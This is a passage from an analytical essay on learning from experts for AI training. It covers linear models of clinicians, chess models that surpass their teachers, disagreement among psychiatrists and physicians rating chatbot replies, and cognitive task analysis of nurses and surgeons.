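But the advantage was 0.11 for copies of novices and only 0.01 for copies of experts. The experts' average *C* was 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so a linear copy of an expert discards more useful knowledge. The advantage was also half as large when judges had to find or read the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that these judges used information the researchers had left out of their formulas.

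Even these figures probably overstate how well the copies do. Many of the laboratory papers gave no value for *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. They also calculated the copies' accuracy from the equation, without testing the copies on new cases. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* warns that earlier reviews did not properly correct for measurement error, which could distort comparisons between groups like these. I would therefore not assume that a linear copy does better than an experienced doctor who examines the patient herself.

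Whether a copy beats the judge can also depend on how the cues are scaled. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%, which seemed to be a rare case of copies doing worse than the judges. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the copies, 72% of the copies beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time, more often than the officers or their copies.

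### How little the weights matter

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether a copy works because it keeps the expert's knowledge and removes her inconsistency. They compared the copies with formulas that kept only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favor. They drew the size of each weight at random and made 10,000 of these formulas for every task. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

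| Task | Judges | Their copies | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
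| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the copies overall, and equal weights beat the copies in all five tasks. This is because weighted sums of the same cues tend to resemble one another. For example, if *X* and *Y* are unrelated cues measured on the same scale, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different cue. Almost any weights with the right signs will therefore come fairly close to the best ones, so the weights an expert has learned add little.

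Dawes still saw a need for experts, because someone has to know which cues to look at, how to read them and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival once a regression combined them.

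If Dawes's result holds more widely, a developer who asks a doctor for one overall score is asking for the part of her judgment that is easiest to replace. But the result applies to tasks with a handful of cues, each of which always counts for or always counts against an outcome. No fixed weighting of a few cues would produce good chess, because whether a move is good depends on the position.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

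A neural network can learn complicated patterns, but it does not automatically remove noise as a regression does. A regression gives a single number, roughly the average rating the judge would give a case, so her good and bad days cancel out. A language model learns how often people make each choice. If 30% of players blunder in a position, a model that imitates them perfectly will blunder there 30% of the time.

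*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model trained to imitate several teachers cannot beat the best of them if every teacher is equally likely to have supplied each example. The model then chooses each move with the average probability that the teachers give it, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best one.

But people who use a model can change its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its most probable choices. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves with the probabilities it learned, while near zero it almost always picks the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues show that the low setting amounts to a majority vote among the teachers.

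Suppose two players face a position with one good move and two bad ones, *A* and *B*. Each player chooses the good move 45% of the time. Otherwise, the first plays *A* and the second plays *B*. A model that learned equally from both gives the good move a probability of 45% and each bad move 27.5%. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from these probabilities and plays no better than the two players. At a temperature near zero, it almost always chooses the most probable move, which is the good one, even though each player misses it 55% of the time.

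The same thing can happen with a single teacher. If a player usually finds the best move and otherwise moves at random, the best move is still the most probable one, and a model trained on the player's moves can recover it by sampling at a low temperature. Goldberg's model of a clinician also removed the clinician's random errors, but by a different method.

To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained models only on games between players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

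At a temperature near zero, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formulas, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95%, so the first model was much stronger than any player it had learned from. Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and different players make it in different places.

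The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not just a noisy version of one rated 2000. The better players' mistakes may reflect things that none of them understand, and a vote among them would not correct those mistakes. In support of this, the researchers found less variety in the stronger group's moves, but they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, which excludes most of the middle of the game. It is also possible that a small model playing without a board cannot get much beyond 1500 by learning from human games, however strong the players.

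Zhang and colleagues found that the models made fewer mistakes than their teachers, but they caution that this is no evidence that the models could find ideas their teachers would never have had.

### Choosing and combining teachers

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes voting and two other ways to surpass a group of teachers, and tests all three with simulated experts who write about a fictional world. The researchers invented the facts of that world, so they could control exactly what each expert knew.

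The first way, skill denoising, is the majority vote from the chess study. Each simulated expert knew as little as 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a low temperature, because the correct answer to a question kept recurring while the wrong answers varied. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

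In skill selection, the model learns from whoever knows the subject. This can work even if most people share the same misconception, as long as those who know better write more about it. If lawyers write most of the text on contracts and doctors most of the text on strokes, a model can learn good answers on both. In the simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

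Professionals with fractionated expertise may not meet this condition. If Kahneman's psychotherapist writes as often about her patients' distant future as about their present state, a model can't tell from the amount of text that she is good at judging only one of them. A company that pays every doctor to answer every medical question creates a similar problem, because the cardiologists then write as much about skin as the dermatologists do.

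The last way is skill generalization, in which the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that founder was born. A model that learned from both would need to combine the two facts to say where the company's founder was born. This was much harder for the model that Abreu and colleagues tested, which answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right, but each step was then a fact that some expert had known. The researchers did not study how a model might discover a skill that none of its teachers had.

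### Errors that everyone shares

None of these methods removes errors that all the judges share. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a model of those judges will reproduce it. Suppose doctors tend to rate confused old patients 5 points too low on an urgency scale, and each doctor's ratings also vary randomly around that mistaken level with a standard deviation of 10 points. If *b* is the shared error, *σ* the standard deviation and *n* the number of doctors, the expected squared error of their average is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. For one doctor, this is 25 + 100 = 125. For 25 doctors, it is 25 + 4 = 29, and adding more doctors can't bring it below 25.

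A low temperature can make a shared error worse. In the chess example, suppose both players prefer the same bad move but still find the good one 45% of the time. The model's most probable move is the bad one, so near a temperature of zero it plays it almost every time and does worse than either player. A model trained on the doctors who believed in bloodletting might have recommended it more consistently than any of them did.

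Copying experts removes the noise in their judgments but keeps the biases they share. The result can look better than it is, because nobody has a reason to check a consistent answer that most experts agree with. Only evidence from outside the group, such as what happened to the patients, would reveal a shared mistake. A majority vote also treats every minority answer as an error, even when the doctors in the minority disagree on principle rather than by mistake.

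## When experts disagree

Suppose three doctors score the short reply that tells the son to get his father to a hospital today, and on a scale from 1 to 5 they give it 5, 4 and 2. The doctor who gave the 2 may have been tired and might give it a 4 tomorrow, in which case her score is noise. She may know less than the others about confusion in old people, in which case the scores reflect unequal skill. Or she may understand the case as well as they do but have a different standard for a good reply, because she thinks a chatbot should ask questions before it sends anyone to a hospital.

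When two experts score the same reply differently, the scores alone cannot show whether the cause is noise, a difference in medical judgment or a difference in standards. If one expert scores the reply again a month later and her score changes, noise is the likely cause. Records of what happened to similar patients could show whose medical judgment is better. If she is applying a different standard, she should disagree with the other expert in the same way on many replies, and she should be able to defend that standard.

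### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two judges agree, but this can make them look better than they are. If two doctors each approve 90% of replies at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the two doctors disagree on 9% of replies, half of the 18% expected by chance, alpha is 0.5, even though they agree on 91%. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly require at least 0.8 and treat anything below 0.67 as too unreliable to use. Alpha can be negative. If one doctor gives every reply a 4 and the other gives every reply a 2, they never agree, and alpha is close to −1.

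The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things being scored. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish a version that measures consistency from one that measures absolute agreement. Suppose one doctor scores three replies 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The second doctor's scores are always two points higher, so their consistency is 1. Their absolute agreement is only 0.33, because absolute agreement counts the second doctor's leniency as error.

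Because the ICC is a share of the total variation in scores, it also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. Doctors whose scores typically differ by half a point will look reliable if the replies range from dangerous to excellent, but unreliable if all the replies are decent.

### How unreliability limits accuracy

Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement, treats each score *X* as a true score *T* plus a random error *E* unrelated to *T*. Reliability, *r*, is the variance of *T* divided by the variance of *X*, or *σ*ₜ²/*σ*ₓ². Because the error is unrelated to the true score, the covariance of *X* and *T* is *σ*ₜ². Their correlation is therefore *σ*ₜ²/(*σ*ₓ*σ*ₜ) = *σ*ₜ/*σ*ₓ, the square root of *r*.

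If doctors' scores have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with the truth can be no higher than 0.5. A model that learns to predict these scores will also look worse than it is when tested on more such scores, because it cannot predict their random part.

High reliability does not guarantee high accuracy, however, because judges can share an error. Suppose every doctor overrates long replies, and the variance is 1 for the replies' true quality, 1 for the shared error and 0.5 for each doctor's own random error. The doctors' reliability is then 2/2.5 = 0.8, which allows a correlation with true quality of up to 0.89. The actual correlation is 1/√2.5, or 0.63, but one could not detect the difference from the scores alone.

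AI graders can be even more consistent without being right. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), four language models judged how safely chatbots treated simulated users, many of them at risk of suicide. When each model repeated the task five times, its ratings agreed almost perfectly, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98. Yet the models missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "high potential for harm".

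### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested whether psychiatrists agree on what a good chatbot reply is. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the users described them. In one of the less direct messages, a man who is drinking too much never mentions alcohol. He says his after-work routine has become more elaborate, his mornings are bad, his work is suffering, and his wife has been giving him looks. Four language models each wrote 90 replies.

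Three psychiatrists with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience spent 90 minutes going over the scoring rules and practicing together. Each then scored all 360 replies on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores, measured as absolute agreement, and the highest correlation those scores could have with a true score under the square-root rule.

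| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Limit for one psychiatrist | Limit for the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
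| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

A reliability below 0.40 is poor by the usual standards. The limits for one psychiatrist apply if a randomly chosen psychiatrist scores each reply, as happens when a company divides up the work. The limit could be higher if the same psychiatrist scored every reply, because consistent strictness does not lower a correlation.

The psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes could do the most damage. Their scores lay on average 0.60 points from their mean for replies about suicidal thoughts, about the same for hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm, and 0.46 for attention deficit disorder. The difference between suicidal thoughts and attention deficit disorder is probably not due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

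Much of the disagreement was systematic. Psychiatrist A gave an average score of 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply states the limits of what a chatbot can do. On this factor, C scored 332 of the 360 replies as 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored as 4. Alpha was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that some psychiatrists scored high where others scored low, but a constant gap between a lenient judge and a strict one is enough to make alpha negative.

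The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. A first asked whether each reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and never try again. C stressed that a reply that suits one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot has almost no information about its user's circumstances. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. A gave high marks as long as the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

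### Whether there is a true score

Jafari and colleagues would object to the limits in the table, because the calculation assumes that each reply has one true score and that the psychiatrists' errors are random. In their view, the question A and C answered has more than one defensible answer. As B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." If they are right, averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3 that neither psychiatrist believes in and that is no closer to the truth than either score.

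The scores for boundaries support this view well. C gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases, which is consistent with C's reason for doing so, and tiredness cannot explain it. But the wording of the scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. A 4 is for replies that state the chatbot's role and recommend professional care, while a 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that recommends a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits neither description. A and C may have resolved this ambiguity differently, and clearer wording might have brought their scores closer without changing what either believed.

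The evidence for rival philosophies is weaker for the other factors. Only one psychiatrist represents each philosophy, so nobody knows whether others who emphasize culture would score as C did. The researchers call the study an existence proof and ask for replication. No psychiatrist scored a reply twice, so random inconsistency could account for an unknown share of the disagreement. The average scores were also fairly high, and if most replies really were decent, even modest disagreements would produce a low ICC.

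The psychiatrists may also have disagreed because they had different patients in mind. They saw one message and one reply, with no history, face or tone of voice. B pointed out that each rater had to imagine who was receiving the reply, and that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another. Two psychiatrists with the same standards could therefore rate it differently.

Some of the psychiatrists' seemingly philosophical disagreement may be about facts. B believes that cold replies drive people away, which someone could test by following users for several months. Psychiatrists rarely get such feedback, so one of the three could be better at predicting what helps without anyone knowing. Evidence about outcomes could narrow the dispute, though A and B might still disagree about how many discouraged users to accept in order to prevent one serious injury.

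The study by Bentley and colleagues shows that clinicians can agree much better on the same subject. Six clinicians judged 90 whole conversations, with three clinicians judging each one, and reached an alpha of 0.77. They all worked for one mental health company, used a detailed 30-item form, and received feedback between batches. Some of the agreement may therefore come from a shared written standard, which isn't necessarily the best one. When two of them disagreed, the most common split was still between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

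### Agreement on expert-graded benchmarks

Developers often use experts' verdicts to measure how good a model is. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, physicians decide whether a model's reply meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two who decided at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Their actual agreement, 77.5%, is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI, using its own measure, put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians and an AI grader.

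Unlike the three psychiatrists, the physicians differed little in overall strictness, which explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. The criterion explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases or deciding differently on different days, but this share also includes real differences between good and bad replies, because their calculation has no separate term for the reply. The calculation also cannot separate a physician's consistent reactions to particular cases from daily variation, because no physician judged the same case twice.

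The study's most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when the question was ambiguous or left out important facts. They disagreed on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the uncertainty was purely medical. Doctors can apparently agree that a medical question is open, but disagree more often when they have to guess what the patient left out. Still, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

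In *GDPval*, also from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals compare pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The work came from 44 occupations and included legal documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If one judgment was a tie and the other picked a winner, the measure counted half an agreement. It does not correct for chance. If ties were rare, random choices would score about 50%, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to full agreement.

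Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate nine experts who scored business proposals in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Before training, the model matched one expert's exact score 34% of the time and another's only 2%, which shows how differently the experts scored. After training, it matched scores for technical validity 36% of the time on average, but scores for innovativeness only 4%. Lin and colleagues conclude that judgments involving values or outside knowledge are harder to imitate. That may be so, but random guessing on a five-point scale would be right 20% of the time, so a rate of 4% suggests that the model consistently scored too high or too low. This could be a fault in the model rather than in the experts.

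Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. When the experts rescored some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been very small, since the published percentages are all exact eighths.

### Averaging, discussing or keeping the disagreement

Averaging works well when disagreement is noise, because independent errors tend to cancel. If one judge's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* judges' scores has a reliability of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By this formula, it would take 10 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8 on active listening and 42 on boundaries. But if psychiatrists hold different standards for boundaries, averaging 42 psychiatrists' scores would only give a precise mean of incompatible views. A reply that half of them score 1 and half score 5 would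 get a 3, the same as a reply that everyone finds mediocre.

When judges differ in skill, a plain average gives too much weight to the weaker ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a well-known alternative, Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates how reliable each judge is and uses those estimates to infer a single correct label. Without known answers, the method has to estimate reliability from patterns of agreement among the judges' labels. It works well if most judges are usually right, but it can penalize a specialist who sees what the others all miss. Where cases with known outcomes exist, checking judges against them avoids that problem.

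Adjudication, in which experts discuss a disputed case until they settle on an answer, works best when the disagreement comes from an oversight or misunderstanding. If one doctor failed to notice that the father's confusion began yesterday, a colleague can quickly point it out. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would have helped their psychiatrists, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible position, and longer discussion might only have produced conformity. Their objection is convincing when experts apply different standards, but discussion could still have revealed that two psychiatrists were imagining different patients. If facts are missing from the case, adding them is better than discussing it.

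The remaining option is to keep the spread of opinion. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training models on the proportion of experts who gave each answer. If seven in ten doctors approve a reply, its training label is "70%" instead of "approved". This preserves information that a majority vote discards, and sometimes a vote has no winner. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) uses 11,310 cyberbullying comments with five labels each, and in 15.5% of them, severity levels tied for the most votes.

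Keeping the full spread of experts' scores makes sense when they apply different standards, but it also keeps the noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) criticizes majority votes for presenting value judgments as facts, yet concedes that a two-to-one split might mean only that one person misread the post. Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their approach before they start scoring, so that developers know which scores belong to which approach. This would help only if several experts shared each approach and scored some cases twice, because otherwise developers could still mistake one person's habits for an approach.

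A chatbot also has to send the son one reply, however many opinions its developers have kept. Doctors who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about how many needless hospital visits are worth one stroke caught early. More ratings cannot settle that disagreement, so the developers have to decide which standard the chatbot will follow. A crisis line might reasonably choose A's standard, but a general chatbot often cannot distinguish a user in danger from one who is just curious.

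## What experts can and cannot say about their own judgment

Jafari and colleagues want experts to state their approach before they score replies, which assumes that the experts know what their approach is. Anyone who asks a doctor for a rubric assumes the same. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1970s, and engineers who tried to build AI from experts' explanations ran into the problem at about the same time.

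### Explanations that only sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

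Polanyi had written that we can know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know." They concluded that people usually explain a judgment by thinking of a sensible reason for that kind of judgment, not by looking back at how they made it. Someone explaining why they preferred a pair of stockings might cite the knit rather than the pair's place on the table, because the knit is a sensible reason to prefer it.

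If explanations come from common ideas about what is sensible, an outsider should be able to guess them. Nisbett and a colleague tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counseling job. Versions of the file differed in five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings, while outsiders guessed the effects without seeing any file. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly.

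Each of these correlations is based on only five details, and critics who reanalyzed the study found signs that the readers did know something about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people in their studies may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. But the comparison with outsiders is still a useful check, because a correct explanation is weak evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger would have given the same one.

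Experts do a little better at explaining their judgments. In several studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave each piece of information, and researchers compared their answers with weights calculated from their actual judgments, much as Goldberg did with his clinicians. The stated and calculated weights differed seriously, but almost every study found some resemblance. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the experts were reciting rules they had been taught, and that a stockbroker's description of how a colleague weighs information might have predicted her own weights equally well. If they are right, experts' explanations are most accurate when their judgments follow rules already found in textbooks.

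Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, were more hopeful. They argued that people can report what they were paying attention to, especially while they are still doing the task. False reports come from asking about things they never attended to, which forces them to guess. Practice makes accurate reporting harder, because a familiar task becomes automatic and leaves few steps in memory. People are also more likely to answer from memory when asked about one occasion than when asked "How do you do these tasks?", which invites them to theorize.

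### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, much of AI depended on asking experts how they did their tasks. An expert system was a program that applied an expert's rules to new cases. One of the best known, Stanford's MYCIN, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. To write such rules, an engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into "if... then" statements, ran the program on test cases and went back to the specialist with its mistakes. Getting rules from experts was far slower than applying them by computer, a problem the builders called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

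Suppose an engineer had asked our doctor for her rule about confused old patients. She might have said that sudden confusion with a fever suggests an infection. The program would then have told the son to wait until Monday, because his father had no fever. The engineer could find this gap by testing the program on a case without a fever. A rule that misdescribes how the doctor decides is harder to detect. If she says she relies on fever but in practice ignores it in old patients, her rule will sound right to her, to the engineer and probably to other doctors.

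Capturing expertise was also slow. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) cites an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. Unspoken knowledge was only part of the difficulty. Specialists also had little time to spare, and hundreds of rules could interact in ways nobody foresaw. The method did sometimes work. Specialists who evaluated MYCIN's advice rated it about as highly as that of Stanford's own experts, but it took years to cover one small area of medicine.

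### Asking about particular cases

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for drawing out what experts know but explain poorly in general terms. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers then asked them about specific incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and created a program to teach new nurses the early signs.

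*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes such interviews about a different illness, a dangerous bowel disease of underweight newborns. Nineteen nurses each talked for up to two hours. The interviewer first asked for an incident in which the nurse had suspected the disease and been right. Together they drew a timeline of the incident, which the interviewer used to ask what the nurse had noticed, thought and suspected at each point. Afterwards the nurse described a false alarm and a case she had missed, if she could recall them.

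The templates in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) follow a similar order, giving the expert time to correct the timeline before the detailed questions begin. Those questions include "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" and how the case compared with typical ones. Hoffman advises interviewers to read the manuals first so that they don't use the expert's time on basic questions, such as what limestone is.

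After the interviews, Militello's team divided the incidents into 117 segments, starting a new one each time a nurse's view of the baby changed. They then counted which cues the nurses mentioned at each level of concern. Textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones, but the nurses' accounts suggested an order. A swelling belly is often harmless, so a nurse who sees it keeps watching. If several early signs occur together with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's color or activity, she usually tells a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discolored abdomen needs immediate attention.

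An engineer could easily turn this into rules, but the study does not show how accurate the rules would be. The nurses were recalling cases whose outcomes they knew, and may have remembered the cues that fitted those outcomes. A count of mentions also can't show how often the same cues appear in babies who stay well. To find that out, someone would have to record the cues for every baby on the ward and see which ones became ill. To her surprise, Militello found few differences between the most experienced nurses and those with one to three years in intensive care. She suggests that two years of nursing may be enough to learn the strategies.

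Some expert knowledge goes unrecorded even though experts can explain it. A weather forecaster told Hoffman's team that she predicted when fog would lift by looking towards downtown and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. She explained this easily, but no official manual would have included it. An interviewer can recover an unwritten rule like this more easily than one that nobody has noticed.

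### How much experts leave out

Sullivan and colleagues measured how much three surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, left out when they taught. Each surgeon was filmed teaching a colonoscopy to a junior doctor, after being told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed all three in detail and used their answers to make one list of essential steps and another of decisions, such as how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm. The table shows how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

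| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), looked at an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. Three experts who taught it left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a reference list. In interviews, they described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% when prompted.

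Every item on these lists is something a surgeon said, so the figures don't measure how much expertise cannot be put into words. The colonoscopy list also includes obtaining consent and checking the equipment, which a teacher might skip because they seem obvious. Some gaps may reflect different ways of working, since each list pools several surgeons' answers. The percentages are also rough, because each study had only three experts. Still, they show that an expert who tries to be complete can leave out half of what she or her colleagues would mention under questioning, and that decisions are easy to omit.

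For AI training, this matters most when a company gives a doctor an hour to write down what a good answer needs. Her list will resemble the unprompted answers.

### Steps inferred from 320 conversations

Researchers can use a language model to look for patterns in what experts do without asking the experts anything. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patterns a model finds are more useful than experts' own explanations. They used excerpts from real online math tutoring conversations with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ended with the child's mistake and had two possible replies, one from the original novice tutor and one that an expert teacher wrote later.

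Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and produced a three-step guide. The tutor decides what kind of error the child has made, picks a strategy from a list of about ten, and identifies the purpose of that strategy from another list. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract how expert teachers think. It produced eight steps, which begin with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the student's effort, go on to explaining the concept, asking questions and giving an example, and end with praise. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote one guide without seeing any conversations and another from the conversations but limited to three steps.

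In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 new mistakes. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored math each received one of the guides, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for sounding human. The table gives the average differences in points.

| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | Novices' remaining gap to experts |
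|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with four experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

Replies written with the eight-step guide scored higher than those written with the interview guide, by about 0.25 points when the model wrote them and by 0.52 when novices did. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Novices who used the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts, but the uncertainty range for the difference, −0.78 to 0.61, is too wide to show that they were equal.

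Most of the advantage was in tone. Novices' replies scored 0.82 points higher on caring with the eight-step guide than with the interview guide, but the difference in usefulness could easily be chance. About 60% of the replies written with the eight-step guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their guide listed it as one option among many. So the model may have produced better instructions without finding anything the experts could not say, since teachers can easily put "acknowledge the student's effort" into words.

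Other comparisons in the study also make it doubtful that the gain came from hidden expertise. A college's web page of general tips for tutors did about as well overall as the eight steps, scoring higher for caring and lower for usefulness. When the researchers let the model search all 420 available conversations, its guide did beat the general tips. Cho and colleagues repeated the first study with two newer Claude models, and the guides those models wrote from conversations again beat the interview guide. But they did not clearly beat the guides the same models wrote without any conversations. A capable model may already know much of what there is to know about correcting a child's arithmetic. With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the interview guide won.

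GPT-4o scored the replies, including its own. Its replies with the eight-step guide scored 0.68 points above the expert teachers' replies, and its replies with no guide scored only 0.04 below them. Either the experts were hardly better than an unguided chatbot, or the scores missed much of what made them experts. As a check, Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the replies. The tutors ranked them in roughly the same order as GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. A different company's model gave similar results. Nobody measured whether any child learned more, and the scores don't show whether a child who hears "Great job" after a wrong answer feels encouraged or thinks the answer was nearly right.

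I think the study is good evidence that examples of expert work can yield practical advice with little effort, since the earlier guide required interviews and this one required only a prompt. It is weaker evidence for the claim in its title. A fairer test would use a skill whose cues are not already widely described online, such as the nurses' ability to spot infections, and measure what happens to the patients.

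### Rubrics as a way of asking

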